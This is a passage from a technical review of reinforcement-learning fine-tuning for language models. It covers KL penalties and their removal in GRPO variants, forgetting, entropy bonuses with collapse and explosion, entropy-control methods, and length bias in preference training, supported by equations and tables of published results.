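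Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this constant push reduces over-optimisation, although one might expect it to do the opposite. As the gap grows in ordinary DPO, the loss flattens out, which they suggest makes it hard to reverse a decline in the probability of both responses. Rafailov and colleagues had used a small tree of choices to show that DPO drifts to sequences outside the training data. In the same tree, TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences.

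They also trained Llama-3-8B models on preference pairs and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The base model won 18.2 per cent of comparisons with DPO, 27.3 with gradual updates and 27.7 with periodic ones. The instruct model won 40.3, 43.5 and 42.8 per cent, respectively. The DPO scores came from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper, not from new runs. The instruct model's uncorrected win rate rose by about 9 points, but much of that gain may reflect longer answers.

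Results were more mixed in direct comparisons on dialogue and summarisation. With Pythia models of three sizes and GPT-4 as the judge, updating the reference model periodically beat ordinary DPO in five of six comparisons, and updating it gradually did so in three.

At the same large KL from the original model, TR-DPO's dialogue responses received higher quality scores than DPO's. Moving the reference seems to have changed the curve of quality against KL, whereas Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning changed only where the policy stopped on that curve. The evidence for TR-DPO is limited to GPT-4's scores on 150 deliberately provocative prompts and a model of 2.8 billion parameters.

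### Dropping the penalty

DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two 2025 variants of GRPO, remove the KL term, so only the clipped advantage remains in the coefficient. Wang and colleagues list several other methods for verifiable rewards that do the same.

One reason to drop the penalty when an answer checker supplies the reward is that there is no learned reward model to exploit. A model learning to reason at length also has to move far from its starting point, so a penalty on distance works against training. Removing the reference saves memory too. PPO with a learned reward and a KL penalty needs four models: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the network that predicts future reward. GRPO with an answer checker and no penalty needs only the policy.

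The headline results of these methods don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. DAPO's developers began with a plain GRPO run that scored 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Besides removing the penalty, they then changed the clipping range, the selection of prompts, the averaging of the loss and the treatment of overlong answers. Dr. GRPO removes two normalisation steps along with the KL term. Liu and colleagues' comparisons isolate the penalty's effect better because nothing else changed. Unpenalised models beat those with a working penalty, but the β of 0.5 was unusually large.

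A policy trained without a penalty doesn't necessarily keep moving away from its starting point. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, a base model, with β = 0 and a verifiable reward. Over about a million training samples, the reward climbed while the KL rose at first and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy.

### When training collapses without it

*Scaling Up RL* accepts the argument for removing the penalty when training starts from a base model. However, its starting model could already produce coherent reasoning, and it found the penalty useful for keeping that model stable. In plain GRPO with β = 0, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced this collapse, as did a higher upper clipping limit and an adaptive entropy bonus. The paper combines the penalty with the higher clipping limit, partly because the adaptive bonus needed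 careful tuning.

Old samples are another reason to keep a penalty. In the asynchronous runs in *A Comedy of Estimators*, training was unstable without one.

In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) reports a more severe failure under sparse reward. A two-layer transformer trained from scratch had to reverse a sequence made of two symbols. It earned a reward only if the whole output was correct, and GRPO drew eight attempts per prompt. The table gives the percentage of outputs with any mistake at the end of training.

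| Sequence length | GRPO, β = 0.04 | GRPO, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 |
| 9 | 30.0 | Over 95 |
| 10 | 50.4 | Over 95 |

The penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch, not from a fixed reference model, and the trainer reused each batch for several passes. The result shows that clipping alone did not keep those passes stable, but it doesn't show whether the policy should stay near its starting point.

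A related experiment suggests how the penalty helped. With sequences of length 8 and 32 attempts per prompt, about 90 per cent of groups initially contained no correct answer. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so its advantages are zero and it affects the update only through the penalty. On the first pass, the penalty has no effect either, because the policy still matches the one that generated the batch. On later passes, it pulls the policy back from changes caused by the successful groups. When Kaddour excluded the groups with equal rewards, GRPO's error rose from 6.3 to 29.7 per cent. DAPO discards such groups because they carry no reward signal. This makes sense without a KL term, but could remove a useful restraint when there is one.

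### Forgetting without a penalty

A policy that moves too far from its starting point may also lose skills that the new training doesn't exercise. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using pass-or-fail rewards and no KL penalty for GRPO, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. The benchmark scores barely changed as GRPO improved on the new task, but fell substantially as supervised fine-tuning improved on it.

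Forward KL from the original model, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting best. In a toy image-classification problem, a quadratic curve in this KL explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93 per cent, and measures of change in the network's weights explained between 34 and 58 per cent. On the language models, forward KL explained 71 per cent.

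To test cause and effect in the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which set of correct labels would move the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a policy trained by reinforcement learning matched that policy's results. The distribution the model learned therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

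Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution near the reference model because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Suppose a checker accepts B and C but not A. The closest policy with no wrong answers is the reference model with A filtered out, which has a reverse KL of 0.92. Supervised training on demonstrations that always give C produces an equally accurate policy, but with a reverse KL of 2.30.

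Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with pass-or-fail rewards converges to the closest correct policy the network can represent. Their argument treats training as repeatedly filtering the policy's samples and refitting the policy to the result, which ordinary gradient steps don't quite do. In the earlier softmax example, B ended up about 24 times as likely as C, which gives a KL of 1.02 at 99 per cent accuracy, when 0.86 would have been enough. This policy is still much closer than one that always gives C.

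*Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that GRPO moves less and forgets less than supervised training, but it finds a weaker link between movement and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. Across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain only about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Some of the difference between the papers could be noise, since *Retaining by Doing* used only 100 examples for each KL estimate.

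Developers can therefore drop the penalty on tasks with checked answers without necessarily losing old skills, because sampling from the policy already partly limits how far it moves from the reference model. Neither paper shows that adding a penalty would reduce forgetting further. *RL's Razor* also doesn't cover very long training with repeated resets, where the total KL could become much larger. *Scaling Up RL* tested its final model on the same kinds of task it had trained on, so its results don't show whether other skills suffered.

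### What laboratories now use

For learned rewards, there is little recent public evidence beyond the remark in Lambert's book that the KL penalty is still the most popular regulariser. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty in a single reinforcement-learning stage that mixes reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. Rules determine the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, while a reward model scores general tasks against criteria written for each prompt. The developers found that the best penalty strength varied by domain and that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none, but they published no values. This would make sense if the penalty mainly guards against errors in a learned reward, though the developers do not give this explanation.

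Developers are increasingly dropping the penalty when training with verifiable rewards, especially for agents that use tools. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it from that 2026 open-weight model's training to speed up improvement, and the recipe for Kimi K3 has neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. In his own team's tests for TMax, a recipe for agents that work through a command line, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0.

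These teams now worry more about the gap between the policy in training and the version that generated the samples. An agent's task can take more than 20 turns, and the policy may change before the task ends. The TMax runs were stable with fewer than five turns and became increasingly unstable beyond ten. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 set the gradient to zero for tokens on which the two versions differ too much. *DeepSeek-V3.2* similarly masks whole responses, but only those with negative advantages. Like PPO's clip, these masks don't limit the total distance from the original model.

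DeepSeek changed its approach again for the V4 models in 2026. It first trains separate experts for different domains, using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and then combines them through on-policy distillation. In this technique, a student model generates responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for them, usually by minimising the reverse KL from the teacher. The KL is then the main training objective, and it keeps the student close to the experts rather than to its own starting point.

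## Entropy bonuses

The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, so developers who drop the penalty lose the bonus too. They can add it back separately as αH, where H is the policy's entropy and α is the bonus's weight. This keeps the policy random without tying it to a reference model. Entropy bonuses have worked well in robotics and games. With language models, small weights have helped little, and slightly larger ones have sometimes ruined training.

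### The push towards rare tokens

Most implementations compute the entropy of each next-token choice and add it to the loss. For a single choice, H = −Σ π log π, and the product rule gives

∇H = −Σ (log π + 1) ∇π = −Σ π log π ∇log π.

The 1 drops out for the same reason a baseline does. The bonus therefore adds −α log π(token) to a token's gradient coefficient. Subtracting the average of this term, αH, as a baseline shows that the bonus raises tokens for which −log π is above H and lowers the rest.

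Suppose a policy gives its best token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over the remaining 149,999 tokens in its vocabulary. The entropy is 0.175. After subtracting the baseline, the coefficient is −0.165α for the best token and about +16.3α for each of the others. The average push on a token is its coefficient times its probability. No single rare token moves much, but the total upward push on the rare tokens equals the downward push on the best token.

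Most of those tokens would make no sense in context, but the bonus still rewards the policy for giving them probability. If the policy gave the remaining 1 per cent to one plausible alternative, its entropy would be only 0.056. Spreading that 1 per cent over the whole vocabulary instead triples the bonus.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, prove a general result about this tail of rare tokens. At most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more, so in a vocabulary of size V, at least V − 1/δ tokens have a probability below δ. For small δ, the factor 1 + log π in the entropy gradient has a size of at least |1 + log δ| for each of these tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary of 152,064 and δ = 0.0001, the sizes add up to at least about 1.17 million. This total is a poor guide to the size of an actual update, because a softmax policy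 multiplies each factor by the token's tiny probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes pressure on probabilities, not the change in the model's parameters.

### How large a weight the policy can stand

With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/α). This did no harm in the three-response example, but a full vocabulary is less forgiving. If one good token earns a reward of 1 and the other 149,999 earn nothing, the optimal probabilities are:

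| α | Good token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 0.08 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 87% |

The break-even point is α = 1/log(150,000), or about 0.084. Developers usually choose values between 0.0001 and 0.01, but even these may still be too large, because a language model receives its reward once per response, while the bonus applies at every token, and most tokens change the expected reward by much less than 1.

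The tail outweighs a good token whenever choosing that token raises the expected reward by less than α log V. With pass-or-fail rewards and 150,000 tokens, this threshold is about 1 percentage point of success at α = 0.001 and 6 points at α = 0.005. On a problem that the model almost never solves, every token's gain falls below the threshold. The process can also reinforce itself, because less coherent text produces fewer correct answers, which further reduces the gain from choosing a good token.

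Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion for whole responses. In his bound on how far a bonus-trained policy can fall short of the best one, the bonus contributes a bias of

α(T log V − log N),

where T is the maximum response length and N is the number of optimal responses. With α = 0.001, 1,000 tokens and a single optimal response, the bias is 11.9, although an answer checker's reward never exceeds 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing in this case. It does show why a weight that suits a game with ten possible moves can be far too large for a language model.

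Shen also tested the effect of sparse solutions in an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. The entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

### Why entropy falls during training

Reward maximisation usually lowers entropy, and the change at each step has a simple approximation. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives it for a softmax policy, where z is a token's score before the softmax and Δz is its change in one update:

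ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz).

The covariance is positive when training raises the scores of tokens that are already likely, and entropy then falls. It is negative when training favours unlikely tokens. Under the plain policy gradient, the change in a token's score, Δz, is proportional to the token's probability times its advantage.

Entropy can rise or fall in the three-response example, where the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the original rewards, the most likely response is the worst, and entropy initially rises at 0.10 times the step size. If a checker accepted only A, the most likely response, entropy would initially fall at 0.08 times the step size. A fall is more typical, because a well-trained language model's most likely tokens are mostly good ones.

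Cui, Zhang and colleagues documented the resulting decline in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained eleven open models from four families with three reinforcement-learning algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in validation score. The scores closely followed

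R = −a exp(H) + b,

with a and b as fitted constants. If this curve held throughout, a policy could improve only by using up entropy, and its score could never exceed b − a.

The curve describes runs in which nobody controlled the entropy, so it need not be a limit on what training can achieve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems while holding its entropy near the starting level. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended at 34.0 per cent, compared with 31.4 per cent in an uncontrolled run whose entropy collapsed.

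### The text at both extremes

After entropy collapse, a model gives near-identical answers to repeated attempts at the same prompt. GRPO then learns little, because the answers tend to be all correct or all incorrect, which makes their advantages zero. The model also becomes overconfident. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model usually gave correct responses a higher probability than incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. An entropy bonus of 0.001 or 0.002 reduced this problem, while a bonus of −0.001 made it worse.

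Entropy explosion produces strings of unrelated tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers to a competition problem before and after an explosion. Before it, the model wrote coherent solution steps, and entropy was high at only a few positions, often where words such as "Once" or "Then" set the direction of the argument. Afterwards, the model's probabilities for the first token were almost uniform over the vocabulary, and entropy was high at nearly every later position too. Each odd token makes the next one harder to predict, so the disorder spreads through the response.

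*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that high entropy tends to accompany useful behaviour, including connecting words such as "because" and "however", the model's attempts to check its own work, and rarely used solutions. High entropy is therefore not a defect in itself, and a good exploration method would keep these choices open without making the words between them random.

### The same weight on different models

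Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus at two weights. Training was stable at α = 0.001, but at α = 0.005 entropy exploded by step 40. In their main comparison, the plain bonus, at a weight that avoided the explosion, averaged 44.5 per cent over five mathematics benchmarks, barely above the 44.2 per cent for Dr. GRPO without a bonus.

Yet a bonus weight of 0.005 worked well in He, Liu and colleagues' *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. The model kept more entropy and scored higher on mathematics and code tests at this weight than at 0.001. The two teams used different starting models, data and training losses, so their results don't show what caused the difference. He and colleagues conclude from their own runs that the bonus's effect is very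 sensitive to both the training data and the weight.

The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on response length. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and varied the maximum response length. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a bonus weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points with a limit of 32 tokens. With a limit of 512, it reduced accuracy by 64.1 points, essentially all the accuracy of the run without a bonus. Weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy at 32 tokens, but the benefit of 0.0001 disappeared at 512. On MATH, the bonus reduced accuracy at every weight once the limit reached 4,096 tokens.

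Huang and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate. If the bonus moves a share ε of the probability to invalid tokens at each step, the probability that a response of T tokens contains none of them is (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.001, this probability is 97 per cent for 32 tokens, 60 per cent for 512 and under 2 per cent for 4,096.

The calculation assumes that one bad token ruins a response, but reasoning models can sometimes recover from mistakes. It also fits the test procedure poorly, because at test time the models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 70 per cent of the probability, which would exclude a small leak into the tail. The bonus must therefore have flattened the policy much more than this, or caused the harm during training, when the policy sampled from the whole vocabulary.

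The best direct evidence that the tail of unlikely tokens makes an entropy bonus harmful comes from Hu and colleagues, who changed only which tokens the bonus covered. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 AIME. The model scored 57.9 per cent without a bonus, 53.2 with a bonus over the full vocabulary and 58.1 with a bonus over only the likely tokens. Leaving out the tail removed the harm but did not make the bonus useful. The drop of 4.7 points is equivalent to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems, and Hu and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so the drop could partly be noise.

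Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, found that entropy collapse was more severe when they trained on 32 examples instead of 1,000. With so few examples, a plain entropy bonus could make entropy explode late in training. Their method, HEAL, adds 384 commonsense reasoning examples and a second reward. This reward compares how entropy varies along a response with the patterns in other responses, and gives an extra point if the closest match comes from a commonsense problem.

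With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, HEAL scored 44.7 per cent in medicine, 37.2 in physics and 41.3 in code, compared with 42.8, 34.4 and 38.3 for the plain bonus. The selected examples without the extra reward gave 43.0, 35.3 and 37.4. Much of HEAL's improvement therefore came from the extra reward, although it changes entropy only indirectly, through the advantage.

### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

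The simplest fix for the tail problem is to leave the tail out of the entropy calculation. Shen's method, AEnt, keeps a fixed percentage of the most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one and computes the entropy of the result. The bonus does not push the omitted tokens in either direction. In the artificial problem with 100,000 actions, this clamped entropy still helped when the ordinary bonus had stopped working.

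AEnt also adjusts α during training, because a fixed value can fail late in a run. In one of Shen's GRPO runs with a constant bonus, entropy was stable for about 200 steps and then fluctuated wildly. AEnt raises α when the clamped entropy falls below a lower limit and reduces α when the entropy exceeds an upper limit, while keeping α within a fixed range. Shen found that AEnt consistently outperformed the baselines in mathematics.

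Trust region entropy, the method *TRE* is named after, has two versions. One always includes the two most likely tokens. The other, TRE-P, includes the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.99. Both multiply the entropy by log V divided by the logarithm of the number of tokens included. For two tokens this factor is about 17, so the nominal weight of 0.001 is equivalent to a weight of about 0.017 on the unscaled entropy.

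| Method | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| PPO with plain bonus | 56.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| PPO with TRE-P | 58.3 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

These scores are percentages of correct answers. The gains from TRE-P are modest but consistent. Including too many tokens weakened the effect. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the smaller model's Countdown score from 67.0 to 65.7. TRE-P also cannot restore the alternatives once a single token has a probability above 0.99, because that token is then the only one in the set and the bonus is zero.

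SIREN, the method proposed by Jiang and colleagues, computes entropy over only the likely tokens and keeps only the most uncertain positions in each response. It then penalises the squared difference between the average entropy at those positions, H, and its starting value, H₀. If the penalty has coefficient α, the effective weight of the entropy bonus is 2α(H₀ − H), which becomes negative when H rises above H₀. SIREN scored 46.1 per cent on the five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.5 for the plain bonus. The gap was wider when the model answered each problem several times and its most common answer was scored, at 54.6 against 49.2.

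Hu and colleagues designed Info-GRPO to create variety between responses instead of between tokens. During training, it adds a random number to half of the prompts. It gives an entropy bonus for responses to the ordinary prompts and an entropy penalty twice as large for responses to the numbered ones. Each number is meant to lead to its own confident line of reasoning.

This raised the 2024 AIME score from 57.9 per cent with GRPO to 62.1 per cent. Making the bonus as large as the penalty lowered the score to 52.5 per cent, which again suggests that the ordinary entropy bonus is the more fragile of the two. Hu and colleagues did not test a version with the same coefficient on every prompt, so the gain could come from the entropy penalty alone.

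### Switching the bonus on below a target

He et al. keep the full-vocabulary bonus but apply it only while entropy is at or below a target of 0.2. The bonus coefficient starts at zero, rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below the target, and falls by the same amount after each step with entropy above it.

Ten consecutive steps below the target bring the weight to 0.05, ten times the value that caused the explosion in Jiang and colleagues' run. The switch reduces this danger by removing the bonus as soon as entropy passes 0.2. The printed rule sets no lower limit on the weight, so a long period above the target would make it negative and the bonus would later act as a penalty. The report states that the weight is never negative, so the implementation presumably stops at zero.

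With this rule, the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B mostly stayed above 0.2 while its AIME score kept improving. He et al. dropped the KL penalty because it pulled the policy back towards the reference model and stalled progress, whereas *Scaling Up RL* kept a much weaker penalty, partly to sustain entropy.

### Raising entropy without an entropy term

Clip-higher, introduced with DAPO, is one of several other methods that change how the advantage reaches the gradient coefficient. It raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before its coefficient becomes zero. A token at 0.9 is unaffected because its old limit of 1.08 was already above the maximum probability of 1. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts rare tokens, and raising it lets their probabilities increase further.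 *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this account with theory and experiments. Clip-higher has no effect when the trainer takes only one on-policy step per batch.

Cui and colleagues base their two methods on the covariance formula. Both methods identify tokens whose log-probability and advantage are both high, because reinforcing these tokens reduces entropy most. Clip-Cov sets the gradient to zero for some of them, while KL-Cov penalises their divergence from the policy that generated the batch.

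*Reasoning with Exploration* adds a limited amount of entropy to the advantage. Unlike with an entropy bonus, the trainer treats the added entropy as a constant when computing gradients. The update therefore further reinforces whichever token the policy chose at an uncertain position, which can make the policy more certain there next time.

Jin and colleagues control entropy by treating tokens differently according to the sign of their advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of all the others. Since likely tokens are sampled most often, this concentrates the policy. A negative advantage usually has the opposite effect. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and at 0.88 when they trained only on those with advantages of zero or less. Their method multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens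 by a weight between 0 and 1, which falls by 0.05 after a step with entropy below 0.2 and otherwise rises by 0.05.

The comparison of all these methods used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, automatically checked mathematics problems and four updates per batch. The last two columns give percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each problem.

| Method | Contains an entropy term? | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
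|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Bonus below a target of 0.2 | Yes | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 |
| Bonus below a target of 0.37 | Yes | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-higher | No | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | No | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | No | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Entropy-shaped advantages | No, entropy is a fixed number | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| Reweighted positive advantages | No | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

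Final entropy varies about thirtyfold across methods, but average accuracy varies by less than three points. Keeping entropy high seems to matter more for solving a problem at least once, and every method that raised entropy beat plain GRPO on that measure. Entropy-shaped advantages left entropy slightly lower than GRPO did, as expected from how they work.

Taking one update per batch gave much of the same benefit. Plain GRPO then ended with an entropy of 0.118 and solved 74.4 per cent of problems at least once, more than most of the specialised methods, though its average accuracy was slightly lower at 44.1 per cent. He et al. also found that extra updates on the same batch sped up collapse and usually lowered test scores. Their run with one update per batch and no entropy control scored 69.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, close to the 70.2 per cent of the released Skywork-OR1-7B.

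Sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated responses are, also affected entropy and learning speed. In an earlier run with a 32-billion-parameter model, a temperature of 0.6 led to very low entropy within about 100 steps and slower learning than a temperature of 1.0.

High entropy can also hurt skills that the training doesn't cover. After training on mathematics alone, Jin and colleagues' GRPO model averaged 12.4 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, while clip-higher scored 5.9 per cent and the bonus with the higher target scored 6.3 per cent. Across training, entropy had a correlation of −0.89 with coding accuracy and +0.63 with instruction-following accuracy. A single entropy target is therefore unlikely to suit every task.

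Results for the covariance methods vary between studies. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, verl's *Recipe* page reports average scores of 45.8 with GRPO, 47.2 with clip-higher, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. When Hu and colleagues retrained these methods on the 7-billion-parameter version, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both averaged 39.3, below GRPO's 41.2. This may be because the larger model has more good alternatives to explore, but the training setups also differed.

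Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes the same difficulties in a search agent trained on a small budget. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in later ones. Clip-higher alone did not solve the problem, but Clip-Cov did, with entropy oscillating less and less. This is one developer's experience with one agent, but it shows that trying to fix collapse can end in explosion.

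### Separate weights in preference tuning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers are checked automatically, but loss of variety is also a problem when the reward is learned from preferences. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with supervised fine-tuning on summarisation and instruction following. Reinforcement learning generalised better to unfamiliar inputs, but its responses were much less diverse.

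Preference training usually has a KL penalty, so developers can change the weight of the entropy already inside it instead of adding a separate bonus. Give the entropy a weight of a and the log-probability under the reference model a weight of b. The objective is

Σ π r + a H(π) + b Σ π log π_ref,

and its optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref^(b/a) exp(r/a).

Setting a = b = β gives the usual KL penalty, and b = 0 gives a pure entropy bonus. Adding an entropy bonus of weight α to a KL penalty of weight β gives a = β + α and b = β. The formula equals the optimum under the usual KL penalty with β = b, raised to the power b/a and renormalised. Increasing a alone therefore flattens the whole distribution over responses, much as a higher sampling temperature flattens the distribution over each next token.

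The same change works in DPO without computing any entropy. Solving the new formula for the reward gives a log π − b log π_ref plus a constant, so the loss for one pair is

−log σ(a[log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)] − b[log π_ref(preferred) − log π_ref(rejected)]).

The gradient coefficients become ±a σ(−z), where z is the number in the outer brackets. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) call this loss H-DPO in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*. They reduced the entropy weight to make the policy sharper, and found that it outperformed DPO on several tasks, including mathematics problems with repeated attempts.

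*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) used the same separation to increase variety. Its models produced responses with more varied wording and meaning, represented a wider range of social views and were more accurate on difficult tasks with repeated sampling. Both papers report better results from repeated sampling, although they changed the entropy weight in opposite directions. The best setting probably depends on how varied and how accurate the starting model is.

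Slocum and colleagues argue that the ordinary KL penalty exaggerates majority opinions. In the earlier example, where 80 per cent of judges preferred one response, DPO with β = 0.1 multiplied that response's odds by about a million. With separate weights, and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the optimal odds are 4^(1/a) to 1, so a = 1 would match the judges' 4 to 1 split.

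If b stays small, a much larger entropy weight also makes very unlikely tokens more probable, because the power b/a flattens the reference model's tail. Suppose that, for one next-token choice, the reference model gives two sensible tokens probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1, and each of 149,998 others a probability of one in a billion. If all the rewards are equal, the optimum gives the tail 0.9 per cent of the probability at b/a = 0.8 and 79 per cent at b/a = 0.5. To match the judges' 4-to-1 split without giving the tail much more probability, a developer would have to raise both weights to about 1, which amounts to a strong ordinary KL penalty. DPO may not reach this optimum in practice, because its fixed pairs contain few nonsense responses and don't directly train the model on them.

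In a rare test of an entropy bonus with a learned reward, Huang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and used PPO with no KL penalty to optimise chat responses. The plain bonus slightly lowered the reward, from 3.24 to 3.19 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 2.88 to 2.87 for the 7-billion-parameter model. TRE-P raised it to 3.88 and 3.03 respectively.

The smaller model was also less prone to collapse than on tasks with checked answers. Its average probability for the most likely next token reached about 0.88 under plain PPO, compared with 0.99 in mathematics, and TRE kept it near 0.80. Huang and colleagues suggest that graded scores allow several good responses, whereas a pass-or-fail reward pushes the policy towards one. Greater randomness accompanied higher reward here, but the same reward model was used to train and grade the policy. Its scores for the training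 data ranged from −3.5 to 4.0, so TRE-P's average of 3.88 is suspiciously close to the top of that range and could partly reflect reward over-optimisation.

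## Length bias and length penalties in preference training

Language models usually write longer answers after preference training, and the extra length can account for most of the gain in learned reward. Because length is easy to measure, developers can penalise it in the reward, adjust the preference loss for it, or train a reward model whose scores don't depend on it.

### Annotators and reward models that favour length

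Annotators choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the preferred response was the longer one in 55.7 per cent of cases in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6 per cent in Stack, where votes on a technical question site decided which answer was preferred. The figure was 63.1 per cent in RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies.

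Reward models trained on these preferences favoured length much more strongly. Singhal and colleagues scored eight responses to each prompt and found average correlations between reward and length of 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. They also found that, during training, the models gave similar scores to both responses in most pairs. When a model scored one response much higher, it was usually the longer one, even when that was the wrong choice. Length is probably easy to learn from data in which most other patterns are hard to find.

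*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a similar correlation in 4,000 responses, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. But the bias depends on what annotators are judging. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness alone, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not make the answers longer. This may be because refusals are often short.

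### How much of the reward gain is length

Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.04. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted the responses by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. The weighted average of these differences estimates how much the reward would have risen if lengths had stayed the same.

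| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with β = 0.12 | 15% | 57% | 19% |

The WebGPT figure of 2 per cent is uncertain because few responses from before and after training fell into the same length band. The stronger penalty produced more overlap and a share of 15 per cent. Stack's share is higher partly because a limit on response length left little room for growth. The method also counts any useful information in a longer answer as an effect of length, so the gain attributed to length isn't all padding.

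In a second experiment, they replaced the learned reward with 1 − |length/L − 1|, which depends only on how close a response's length is to a target L. The table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, with average lengths in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
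| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Singhal and colleagues found that a reward measuring only length did about as well as the learned reward. The judges' preference for longer answers can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the length reward with a KL penalty beat methods that produced longer answers. They suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive text.

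### The KL penalty and length

A KL penalty in the reward also grows with length. If the policy diverges from the reference model by 0.02 nats per token and β is 0.05, the penalty subtracts 0.2 from the reward for a 200-token response and 2.0 for a 2,000-token response. At that rate of divergence, it acts like a length penalty of 0.001 per token.

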